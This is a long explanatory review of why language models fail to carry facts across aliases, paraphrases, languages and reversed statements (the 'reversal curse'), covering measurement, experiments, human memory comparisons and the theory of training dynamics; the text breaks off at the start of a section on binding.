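# Why language models fail to apply known equivalences across names, aliases and wordings

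## What counts as an equivalence, and how is a failure to apply it measured?

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to look up facts. Their answers can change when the same person is referred to by a different name. In an example from *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026), the model Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, which is a pseudonym of Guetta.

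Similar failures occur when a question reverses the order in which a text stated a fact, uses a synonym, or is in another language. They matter beyond trivia because a developer who removes dangerous information from a model, or trains it to decline a request, needs the change to hold when somebody words the request differently.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain training through a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised. A player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after each wrong guess. Pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, is much the same game played over billions of words. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). A learning algorithm compares this prediction with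 the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token a little more probable. This is called next-token prediction. Models that also generate text from left to right, adding each new token to the text before predicting the next, are called autoregressive.

A language model that often sees "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" followed by "Virginia Woolf" in training learns to give that name a high probability as the continuation. In that sense it has learned who wrote the book, although no step in training enters the fact explicitly.

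Fine-tuning means training an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of texts. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or do better in some field. Researchers also use it to put invented facts into a model and see what the model can do with them.

A fact can also reach a model through the prompt, the text a user types in. The weights stay as they were, and the model simply has the fact in front of it. So there is in-weights knowledge, which training has left in the parameters, and in-context knowledge, which the model can read off the page. The two behave very differently. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, such as a Daphne Barrington who directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". When they fine-tuned a model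 on sentences that put the name first and then tested it with the description first, accuracy was near zero. When they put the same sentences into the prompt, the model got nearly everything right. (The failure after fine-tuning is an instance of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot produce A when asked about B.)

Many current models also write intermediate text, or thinking, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this text "chains of thought". It slightly blurs the line between recalled and in-context information, because anything a model writes there from memory is in context from then on.

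### Four kinds of equivalence

An equivalence, as the word is used here, is a relation that lets one expression replace another without changing which answer is correct.

The simplest equivalence is between two names for one thing. Nishida and colleagues collected theirs from Wikipedia, where a search for "NYT" redirects to the article "The New York Times". The article title is the canonical name, meaning the one a reference source treats as standard, and "NYT" is an alias. Each string is a surface form. Not every Wikipedia redirect gives an equivalence. A book's title sometimes redirects to the article on its author, and a question about the book has a different answer from the same question about the author. The researchers excluded such redirects, along with aliases that matched the name of something else in Wikidata, the database that supplied their facts.

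A relation and its inverse form another kind of equivalence. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of "B's mother is A" and the question "Who is A's son?", which is slightly imprecise because B could be a daughter or have brothers. Their test sentences are more precise. For example, if femp are more dangerous than glon, then glon are less dangerous than femp. The words are nonsense so that the fact cannot have appeared in any model's earlier training data. The two statements in an inverse pair are equivalent, but the questions built on them have different answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the source text names Oasis first, then "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" is a direct question and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" is a reverse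 one. The reverse question is fair only if it has a single answer, so the researchers used web searches to find and remove facts where it had several.

Synonyms and paraphrases change the wording around the names. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) give the example of "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", which should both lead to the channel Showtime. Few paraphrases are exact, so Elazar and colleagues accept what linguists call quasi-paraphrases, wordings close enough that an ordinary reader takes them to mean the same. Language-processing students agreed with their judgements on 95.5% of the pairs. Handling synonyms is also different from handling grammar, and *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) tests it separately from a network's ability to recombine known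 parts and rules.

The last kind of equivalence is between versions of the same content in different languages or scripts. *The Dream of the Red Chamber* and 红楼梦 are the same novel, so a question about its author has the same answer, Cao Xueqin, under either title. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports that two multilingual models were about as consistent in English as an English-only model, but considerably less consistent in other languages. These results compare wordings within each language, so they don't show whether a fact learned in English is available in Chinese.

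### When one name may replace another

Under a rule of logic, if two names refer to the same thing (philosophers say they co-refer), a true sentence containing one stays true when the other replaces it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives an example: Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, and Istanbul is Constantinople, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. Every alias test relies on this rule. If "DJ" is a right answer for David Guetta, it must also be a right answer for his alias, Jack Back.

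The rule has exceptions, which a careless test could count as failures. One exception is a sentence about the name itself. "Istanbul" has eight letters and "Constantinople" has fourteen, so a model that gives different letter counts for the two has not made a mistake.

The classic exception is reports of belief, and it goes back to an 1892 paper by the German logician Gottlob Frege. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* explains, anyone can know without looking at the sky that the morning star is the morning star, but it took astronomy to discover that the morning star is the evening star. Someone who doesn't know this may well believe that the morning star is a planet without believing that the evening star is one. Swapping the names after "she believes that" therefore seems to turn a true report into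 a false one. Frege explained this by distinguishing the thing a name denotes from the name's sense, which is a way of conceiving that thing. He held that after "believes that" the name denotes its sense instead. Philosophers still disagree about whether the substitution really fails or only appears to. Tests can avoid the problem by asking about facts such as birthplaces and occupations rather than about what people believe.

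The belief cases also show how people can get an alias question wrong. The Stanford entry imagines a man called John who learns the name "Mark Twain" from reading *Huckleberry Finn* and the name "Samuel Clemens" from studying nineteenth-century American authors. Nobody has told him that they are the same man, so he may say no if asked whether Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. There is nothing wrong with his reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* makes this point about Lois Lane, who admires Superman and does not realise that he is her colleague Clark Kent. It would be wrong to call her irrational, because she is missing a piece of information.

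Likewise, a model's wrong answer about Jack Back looks strange only if the model also has the information that Jack Back is David Guetta.

### Consistency and retention

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions under the canonical name and the same 100 under an alias, and gets this result:

| | Right under the alias | Wrong under the alias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under the canonical name | 45 | 15 | 60 |
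| Wrong under the canonical name | 5 | 35 | 40 |

Consistency is the share of pairs on which the model is right both times or wrong both times. Here the model is right both times on 45 of 100 pairs and wrong both times on 35, so consistency is 80%. Retention is the share of facts answered correctly under the canonical name that are also answered correctly under the alias. Here that is 45 out of 60, or 75%.

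The 35 pairs that the model got wrong under both names count as consistent because consistency measures whether changing the name changed the outcome, and in those pairs the alias did no visible damage. A model can therefore score well through ignorance. If it got every question wrong, its consistency would be perfect and its retention would be undefined, because it would have no correct answers to retain. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that shows the same problem. For each type of question, it always gives the most common answer, whatever the subject. It was right 23.1% of the time and 100% consistent.

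The two measures can differ widely in real data. Nishida and colleagues did a preliminary test of Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs, and their counts give a consistency of about 76% and a retention of about 60%. Consistency is this high largely because the model was wrong under both names in 6,775 of the pairs.

Retention depends on which name comes first. The 75% starts from correct answers under the canonical name, so it excludes the 5 pairs in the table where only the alias worked. Starting from the alias, the model keeps 45 of 50 correct answers (90%) when the canonical name replaces it. Retention also counts lucky guesses. A model can guess "actor" or "soccer" correctly under one name and miss it under the other, and that loss has little to do with the alias.

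Researchers also define consistency differently. Elazar and colleagues check whether a model's answers match, even when both are wrong. If a model says that *Seinfeld* premiered on NBC and originally aired on ABC, they count the pair as inconsistent. Nishida and colleagues compare only whether each answer is right, so they count two different wrong answers as consistent. Percentages from the two papers therefore should not be compared directly. Elazar and colleagues also report a stricter score, which credits a model with a fact only if it answers correctly under every wording. BERT-large's accuracy was 48.1% on the standard wording and 29.5% on the stricter score.

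### Three causes of a wrong answer

Neither measure distinguishes between the three possible reasons for a wrong answer: the model may never have stored the fact, it may have stored the fact but not the equivalence, as in John's situation, or it may have stored both but fail to combine them. An alias question is in effect a two-hop question, which requires combining two stored facts (Jack Back is David Guetta, and David Guetta is a DJ).

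For the 15 pairs in the table that the model got right under the canonical name and wrong under the alias, it has the fact, unless it guessed, so the failure lies in the equivalence or in combining it with the fact. The 35 pairs that the model got wrong under both names are harder to interpret, because a wrong answer under the canonical name does not show that the model lacks the fact. For example, Pythia-12B gave José García Castro's sport as baseball, but correctly answered soccer when asked about Pepillo II, who is the same man.

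To find out whether a model has stored a fact, then, it helps to make the question as easy as possible. Calderon and colleagues give the model the original Wikipedia text, cut off just before the answer, and let it continue. In a variant they replace the last sentence with a question. They collect eight responses to each, with thinking switched off so that the model cannot work out a fact it has not stored, and compute

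g = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. If g is above one half on either task, they count the fact as encoded, meaning that the weights hold it. To count as known, a fact has to pass the same threshold on all four of a set of ordinary questions, two direct and two reverse. The gap between encoding and knowing is a failure of recall.

The design is sensible, since one success is decent evidence that a model has stored a fact, and robust knowledge shouldn't depend on phrasing. But it biases the result, because passing one test of two is much easier than passing four of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four questions would pass all of them only about 66% of the time. Some of what looks like failed recall will therefore be ordinary unreliability.

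Whether a model knows an equivalence has to be tested separately, most obviously by asking it. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B yes-or-no questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?", mixed with questions about false pairs, which they made by altering a letter or substituting a similar but different thing. The model accepted 33% of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones, for an average of 52%, when guessing would give 50%. The model may lack most of the equivalences, or this rather old model may be poor at yes-or-no questions and lean towards "no". The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even a "yes" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question supplies both names, whereas a question about Jack Back requires the model to come up with "David Guetta" itself.

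Suppose the model, when asked, links the names in 9 of the 15 lost pairs. Given the cautions above, those 9 may be failures to combine, and the other 6 may be missing equivalences.

Inverses need slightly different treatment because the equivalence is a general rule (if A is B's mother, B is A's child) rather than a separate fact about each pair of names. Lampinen and colleagues got near-perfect reversals when the facts were in the prompt, which suggests that the model can apply such a rule to statements in its context. When the same model fails to reverse a fact from its training, a missing rule is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

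## How was the reversal curse shown, and how general is it?

Daphne Barrington and the other invented celebrities in Lampinen and colleagues' tests come from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which named the effect. The paper used invented people because a model may already have read a real fact stated in both directions.

### Invented celebrities and reversed instructions

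In their first experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write names and descriptions, and paired them at random. Thirty of the resulting facts, including the one about Barrington, always put the name first, and another thirty always put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). A further thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents. The model was not tested on these, but the researchers hoped it would learn from them that such facts can be stated in either order. Every fact appeared in 30 wordings per order, because earlier work had found that paraphrases help a model generalise. The researchers then fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3 on these documents and asked about the facts in wordings not used in training.

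The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did well on the description-first facts as long as the question gave the description: it produced the right name 96.7% of the time. When the question gave the name and wanted the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. On the name-first facts it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. (The 50.0% is low partly because the answer had to match exactly, and a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.)

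A model with zero accuracy could still have learned something, for example if training raised the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a thousand. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same training set. They tested 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes, and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. In 11 of the 12, the random name was on average slightly more probable. With only 30 names, the test could have missed a small effect, but probably not one large enough to be useful.

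"The Reversal Curse" reports several attempts to make the failure go away, none of which worked. Larger models did no better than small ones, and Llama-1, a model family from Meta, did no better than GPT-3. Neither the paraphrases nor the facts that appeared in both orders helped in reverse. Changing other training settings made no difference. Increasing the dataset from 3,600 documents to 40,000 did not help either, though this was tried only once, on a small model. Prompt tuning, which learns an artificial prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, gave the same result.

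The third experiment used instructions instead of facts about people. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". In one dataset the instruction put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), and in the other it put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training text also contained the question followed directly by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. On the other 100 pairs, models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time after question-first instructions and less than 7% of the time after answer-first ones. Berglund and colleagues attributed even those few correct answers to chance, because the models tended to repeat an answer from training that suited the topic, and it was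 occasionally the right one.

As in Lampinen and colleagues' tests, the failure disappeared when the statement was in the prompt. After three worked examples, every size of GPT-3 reversed the celebrity facts almost without error. The lowest score in either direction was 96.67%, from the smallest model, which had 350 million parameters. Yet even the largest model could not reverse statements it had learned in training.

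### Real people and real texts

The second experiment is the one people tend to remember, but it is also the weakest evidence. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for the child. GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It named the celebrity for 33% of the pairs, even though the researchers asked ten times and accepted a single right answer. They asked repeatedly because a parent may have other children, whom the model could correctly name instead. Since GPT-4 had supplied all 1,573 pairs itself, this means it could reverse only a third of the facts it had already stated.

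Berglund and colleagues call their GPT-4 result tentative, mainly because they did not know what was in the model's training text. The reversal curse concerns facts that a model has seen in only one order. They suspect that sentences like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" are rare, but they could not check. OpenAI might also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, so they tested Llama-1 models, which had no such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

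The two questions also differ in how well known their starting names are. One starts from a film star, whose name appears many thousands of times in the training data, and the other from someone hardly anyone has written about. A model may be less able to recall anything from a rare name. The experiment therefore shows a large gap in practice, but not how much of it comes from word order.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, give an example that doesn't depend on a rare name. They showed GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for either the next sentence or the preceding one. GPT-4 got the next sentence right 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. Both questions use the same book, so fame can't explain the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li offer this only as an illustration, since they didn't control GPT-4's training either.

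They also found that GPT-4 could get round the problem when asked for the Bible verse before a given one, if it wrote out its steps. It produced the number of the given verse, say 9:5, subtracted one, and recalled the text of 9:4. This works because many online copies of the Bible have verse numbers both before and after the verses, so the model had learned to go from text to number as well as from number to text. Most facts aren't numbered this way, so the method doesn't apply to them.

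The curse matters more often in ordinary use when more facts appear in the training data in only one order. Berglund and colleagues point out that very large training sets probably state useful information many times and in different orders, which would hide the problem. They expect it to show mostly with people and things that few texts mention.

### Is fine-tuning to blame?

Models learn most of what they know during pretraining, not from a few thousand short sentences added afterward. If the same facts had appeared in pretraining, the model might have learned them in both directions.

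Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name first, followed by their birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. The researchers then trained the models to answer reverse questions about half of the people, such as who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, and tested them on the other half. The models had much more help than in the celebrity test, because they saw worked examples for 50,000 people, while GPT-3 had 30 facts in both orders.

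Accuracy on the other half was close to zero, even when the question gave all six facts and the model had to produce only a first name. It stayed near zero when each person had five biographies in different wordings, with the sentences in random order, although the same variety raised accuracy on forward questions above 96%. Using larger models and up to 50 times as many people did not change the result. Accuracy rose only when the researchers rewrote the biographies to put some of the facts before the name, and they point out that the question is then no longer a reverse one.

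*Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) reports much the same result for real facts from Wikidata. As training went on, the models recalled more of the facts in the direction they had seen, but improved only a little on the inverses, which were not in the training data.

The pretraining of a large commercial model is harder to investigate, because repeating it with different text would cost too much. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) avoided repeating it by using influence functions, which estimate how much more probable a given answer would become if the training data contained an extra copy of some text. They studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the texts that most increased the probability of "George Washington" consistently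 mentioned the presidency before the name.

They then wrote test sentences about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording the sentence reduced its influence only slightly as long as the name came after the rest. When they put the name first ("Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia"), the influence was much smaller. Deleting the words about the presidency did not change the remaining influence, so it came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone. By this measure, the reversed sentence taught the model nothing about which office Pfaff held.

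Translation showed the same pattern. For a prompt to translate English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly had English followed by its Mandarin translation. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages cut the influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print, it fell by a factor of only about four, from 0.116 to 0.030. But the Mandarin text without any English scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence can be attributed to the Mandarin alone rather than to its pairing with the English.

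The influence results are calculations of what training would do, and nobody retrained the models to check them. Grosse and colleagues warn that their estimate holds only for small changes around the model's final weights, so it could miss a more roundabout way of learning to reverse. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions on small models, found that interactions between training examples played a considerable role even for language features chosen because they plausibly depend on specific examples. A score for one text at a time can miss those interactions. The influence results would be fairly weak evidence on their own, but Allen-Zhu and Li found the same thing by training models on each version of the text.

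### Reversed facts that a model can use

From their near-zero scores, Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". That is too strong. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' one-directional celebrity facts and then tested them in two ways. Some questions were open, as before, and others came with four options. One of the models, LLaMA2-13B-chat, scored as follows:

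| Order in training | What the question gives | What it asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | Description | 95.6 | 66.8 |
| Name first | Description | Name | 2.2 | 70.3 |
| Description first | Name | Description | 5.7 | 25.5 |
| Description first | Description | Name | 91.0 | 27.8 |

The scores for open questions measure how many words of the right answer appear in the response. The multiple-choice scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly, and random guessing would give 25%.

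The model showed the reversal curse on open questions, but when given four options it could answer reverse questions about the name-first facts (70.3 against 2.2). All six models did this, with scores between 65% and 78%. In the last row, the model did worse with options than without them, even though the right answer was among them. For example, it correctly answered an open question about who composed "Abyssal Melodies" with Uriah Hawthorne, but picked Leona Hargrove when it had to choose between four names that included Hawthorne's.

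Lin and colleagues explain both results by a bias towards recalling from names. Suppose a question gives a description and four names. A model can recall what it has learned about each name and see which one fits. This works after name-first training because the model has learned to go from name to description. After description-first training, it recalls nothing from the names. It could ignore them and go straight from the description to the name, as it does with open-ended questions, but it seems to start from the names anyway.

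To test this idea, Lin and colleagues told the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. When a question described one of the description-first celebrities, the fact still began with a name 70% to 89% of the time, although starting with the name didn't help. LLaMA2-13B-chat, for instance, wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies", then chose Pendleton. The original chat models, without the extra training, began with the name more than 90% of the time in questions about real celebrities such as J.K. Rowling. Lin and colleagues also measured how strongly different parts of the prompt affected the answer inside two of the models, and names had a stronger effect than descriptions in the middle and later layers. Both kinds of evidence are indirect. What a model writes before answering may not match what it does when it answers immediately, and the internal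 measure shows that names matter but not what the model does with them.

After description-first training, scores were no better than guessing. This is evidence against a simpler explanation for the good scores, that the model just picks the name it has seen near that description. A name and a description are near each other whichever comes first, so picking names that way would give equally good scores for both training orders.

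The pattern appeared in two models with 70 billion parameters, and it extended beyond people's names to the titles of invented novels. In that test, the models could use facts that put the title before the plot, but not facts that put the plot first. The pattern also persisted when Lin and colleagues made up names as long as the descriptions. They suspect that the bias comes from ordinary writing habits. In a sample of English Wikipedia, 76.9% of the sentences that contained a person's name had a name as their grammatical subject. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether training a model on text with the opposite habit would reverse the bias.

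The multiple-choice scores show that the name-first fact is in the weights and that the model can use it on a reverse question once something else supplies the name. Lin and colleagues take the scores as evidence that a model understands that A and B are the same, but a model could get them without understanding this. If their own account is right, the model recalls in the trained direction, once for each name on the list, and never has to get from the description to the name. The curse is then a failure to come up with A when only B is given. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and Calderon and colleagues have since put direct and reverse questions to newer ones.

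### Do people learn pairs in both directions?

People also find some things hard to say backwards, such as the alphabet, which Berglund and colleagues mention. It would be useful to know whether the reversal curse is specific to language models or affects anyone who learns things in order.

Psychologists have long studied this with paired associates, where a person studies pairs of words, then sees one word of a pair and tries to recall the other. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, reviewed these experiments and found that in the great majority, people recalled the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. Equal averages don't prove that a pair is stored as a single two-way link, because two separate links could happen to be equally strong. So Kahana tested each pair twice, once in each direction. If the links were independent, success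 in one direction would not predict success in the other. The correlation was close to 1, as was the correlation between two tests in the same direction.

People do sometimes recall better in one direction. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found that forward recall was better than backward recall when people studied three words in a row instead of two, which fits the examples of the alphabet and perhaps *Pride and Prejudice*. Kahana also describes experiments in which nouns were better cues than adjectives, whichever came first during study. This looks a little like the models' bias toward names, except that the order in training was decisive for the models.

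A pair of random words is also a poor substitute for a meaningful statement. Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, compared unrelated pairs such as "baker" and "mountain" with related ones such as "hunter" and "forest". They tested each pair up to eight times, switching direction every time. With unrelated pairs, people improved from each test to the next, as expected if practice in either direction strengthened a single link. With related pairs, practice helped only later tests in the same direction. So people may well store a meaningful pair as two separate links, much as models appear to, but people seem to form both. When the direction first switched on related pairs, they did about as well as on the previous test, whereas GPT-3's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 0.1% when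 the direction was reversed.

In that experiment both words were on the screen together during study, so neither came first. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, cite a survey of 37 human studies which concluded that nearly all of them had also shown the two items together or had otherwise helped people to reverse the pairs. Their own experiments avoid this. People learned by trial and error which of two pictures went with a third. In some pairs, picture B was the right choice for picture A, but A was a wrong choice for B. Anyone who reverses pairs without being told to will do worse on these trials. People scored 54% on them and 71% on comparable trials without this conflict. When a one-second gap separated the pictures, so that they never appeared together, the scores were 58% and 75%. Pigeons had shown no such difference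 in an earlier version of the task.

Brain scans also suggest that people reverse learned pairs more readily than other animals do. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025) taught 31 people pairs of pictures and sounds over three days, always presenting each pair in the same order. In the scanner, wrong pairings then produced a surprise response in both the learned order and the reverse order, with no significant difference. Macaques showed the response only in the learned order, though just two of them took part in this version of the experiment. Baboons in another study did learn a little about the reverse direction. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons* reports that, after learning pairs in one direction, they were right 54.1% of the time when they first met the same pairs reversed,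 and 45.6% of the time when the reversed pairs were mismatched. Guessing would give 50%.

None of these experiments asked people to learn sentences like the one about Daphne Barrington. People studying a pair of words can also rehearse it backwards in their heads, while a model in ordinary training only predicts the next token. The comparison is therefore loose, but Berglund and colleagues found no research on human memory that showed a complete failure in the reverse direction, which is the normal result for the fine-tuned models.

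## Why does learning "A is B" not teach "B is A"?

Researchers worked out the two main explanations in networks small enough to analyse. One is about which weights a training step changes. The other is about how a model represents a person or thing when it reads the name, compared with when it produces the name.

### One training step, worked through

The first explanation comes from Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. They simplify a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, until everything it knows about which token follows which is in one table of numbers, called W here. Each row of W stands for a token the model has read, and each column for a token that might be the answer. The entry W_AB is the model's score for answering B after reading A. To get a probability, the model takes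 the exponential of that score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in the same row:

p(B | A) = exp(W_AB) / [exp(W_AA) + exp(W_AB) + exp(W_AC) + exp(W_AD)]

If the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and every entry of W starts at zero, each token initially has a probability of 0.25, whatever the input.

Now train the model on A followed by B. The usual learning algorithm, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to how much that weight affects the error. Here this gives a simple rule for row A. For each token, take 1 if it was the actual answer and 0 if it wasn't, subtract the probability the model gave it, and add the result, times a step size, to its entry. With a step size of 1, B's entry rises by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the other three fall by 0.25:

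| After reading | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exponentials in row A are now about 2.117 for B and 0.779 for each of the others, so the probability of B given A is 2.117 / 4.453, or about 0.475. A second step raises it to about 0.65, and more steps bring it close to 1.

The probability of A given B is still exactly 0.25. The model used only row A to predict what follows A, so row B had no effect on the error and gradient descent does not change it. Predicting A from B depends on W_BA, which is a different number from W_AB, and training on A followed by B never raises it.

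One possible fix is to make training treat both directions alike. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained this way on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John". The symmetry would have to apply only to relations that are inverses of each other, and they think building that into a large model by hand, pair by pair, would be intractable.

The same table explains a failure with aliases. Suppose the training text contains "Jack Back is David Guetta" and "David Guetta is a DJ", and treat each name and occupation as one token. The first sentence raises the score for "David Guetta" in Jack Back's row, and the second raises the score for "DJ" in David Guetta's row, but neither raises the score for "DJ" in Jack Back's row. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that a model that has learned A to B and B to C almost perfectly, from separate sentences, still gives C no more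 than chance probability after A. They argue that writing out intermediate steps helps because, once the model has written B, each step is one it has already learned.

### What the proof assumes

The proof covers three-token sentences made up of an entity, an arrow for the relation, and another entity. The training set contains many pairs in both directions ("A → B" and "B ← A"), so the model could learn that the two arrows are inverses. Other pairs appear in only one direction. For these, Zhu and colleagues show that the probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer stays at or below 1/M, the chance of picking it at random from a vocabulary of M tokens.

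The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that every entity is a single token, and that two of the transformer's weight matrices are merged into one. The result is also less impressive than it sounds, because in this version of the transformer the last token can attend only to the tokens before it, not to itself. In the three-token sentences used here, the last token before the answer is the arrow, so the model predicts the answer from the first entity alone and gives the same answers after "A →" as after "A ←". It therefore could not apply the rule that the arrows are inverses, and the two-way pairs do not help.

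Zhu and colleagues also analyse a slightly more realistic model in which tokens are not completely separate. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it inside the network, and the embeddings of two tokens can overlap a little. In this model, training on x followed by y does change the score for x after y, but only by roughly the square of the overlap between them. If the overlap is 0.1, where 1 would mean identical, the reverse score moves about 1% as far as the forward one. Random vectors with many entries overlap very little, so almost nothing carries over. Their theorem puts a limit on how much the reverse error can fall:

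L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ [L(t) / L(0)]^ε

L is the training error, L_rev is the error on the reverse question, and t is the training time. ε can be arbitrarily close to zero if the embeddings are long enough. If ε = 0.01 and training cuts the training error to a thousandth of its starting value, the reverse error will still be at least 93% of its starting value.

### Do deeper networks behave the same way?

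Real language models have many layers, so Zhu and colleagues trained transformers with 24 layers on the same kind of data. They used 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one, with one token per entity. The networks learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but on the 60 reverse questions, the probability of the right answer stayed the same or fell. Zhu and colleagues then gave the network a single entity and looked at its score for the partner. The scores were high for every direction that appeared in training and close to zero for the missing ones, as in the table above.

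They saw the same failure with 12 and 48 layers, with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, and with names of two or three tokens. But when the forward statement was in the prompt, networks trained on that kind of task could complete the reverse. This matches what Berglund and colleagues found with GPT-3.

These experiments show that the failure isn't limited to one-layer models. They are weaker evidence of its cause, because a deep network could produce the same pattern of scores for a different reason. Also, 140 pairs is a small number for learning a general rule.

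The merged matrices were a more specific worry. In a transformer layer, information from earlier tokens passes through a "value" matrix and then an "output" matrix. Theorists often replace the two with their product to simplify the mathematics. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found that this can change what a model learns. They taught small models facts such as where people live and, for some of those people, which language they speak. A one-layer model with separate matrices inferred the language of the remaining people from where they lived, but the same model with merged matrices could not.

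This is because gradient descent on two separate matrices favours solutions that reuse a few patterns for many people, while the merged version can store each person's answer separately. Mathematically, gradient descent on the separate matrices minimises the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of its singular values. Huang and colleagues therefore advise caution about merging the matrices, as the 2024 proof did. Hanlin Zhu, the first author of that proof, also co-wrote this paper.

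The proof's conclusion also holds with separate matrices. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, repeated the analysis this way, training the model only on forward facts, and found that the right name got exactly the same score on the reverse question as every other candidate. Their model also lets the relation affect the answer, though in a very simple way, since they fix the embedding of the reverse relation as the exact opposite of the forward one. They included no two-way pairs in training, so the result doesn't show whether such pairs would help a model of this kind. They also prove that extra sentences which don't state the reverse fact can give the right name an advantage, so the failure is not inevitable even with one layer.

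### Is the rule missing?

Models can reverse statements in their prompts, which already suggests that they don't lack rules such as "father" being the inverse of "son". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (a different Zhu), found a neat way to test this for facts learned in training. They trained small models from scratch on invented families. Suppose the text says "A is the father of B", and nothing about who is whose son. Then consider two questions:

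- "Who is the son of A?" The model has to know that "son" is the inverse of "father", but it goes from A to B, as the text did.
- "Who is the father of B?" The model needs no inverse, because the text states this fact outright, but it has to go from B to A.

Models scored over 95% on the first question but only around 50% on the second, the opposite of what we would expect if the rule were the problem. They did better on a fact they had to infer than on one they had read, as long as the names came in the right order. The gap was similar for symmetric relations such as friendship, which have no inverse word to learn.

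This is good evidence that word order matters more than the rule, at least in these models. The 50% is also far above the zero that Berglund and colleagues found, possibly because the training text put several facts about a family into one paragraph and shuffled the sentences, so a father's name could sometimes come after his child's. Zhu, Liu and colleagues used text made from templates and did not test whether the gap between the two orders is the same in a model with ordinary pretraining.

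### The binding explanation

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that a transformer can reverse facts when the entities are represented in certain ways. This suggests that the failure isn't only due to training on A to B leaving the reverse weights unchanged, because then the transformer should fail however the entities are represented.

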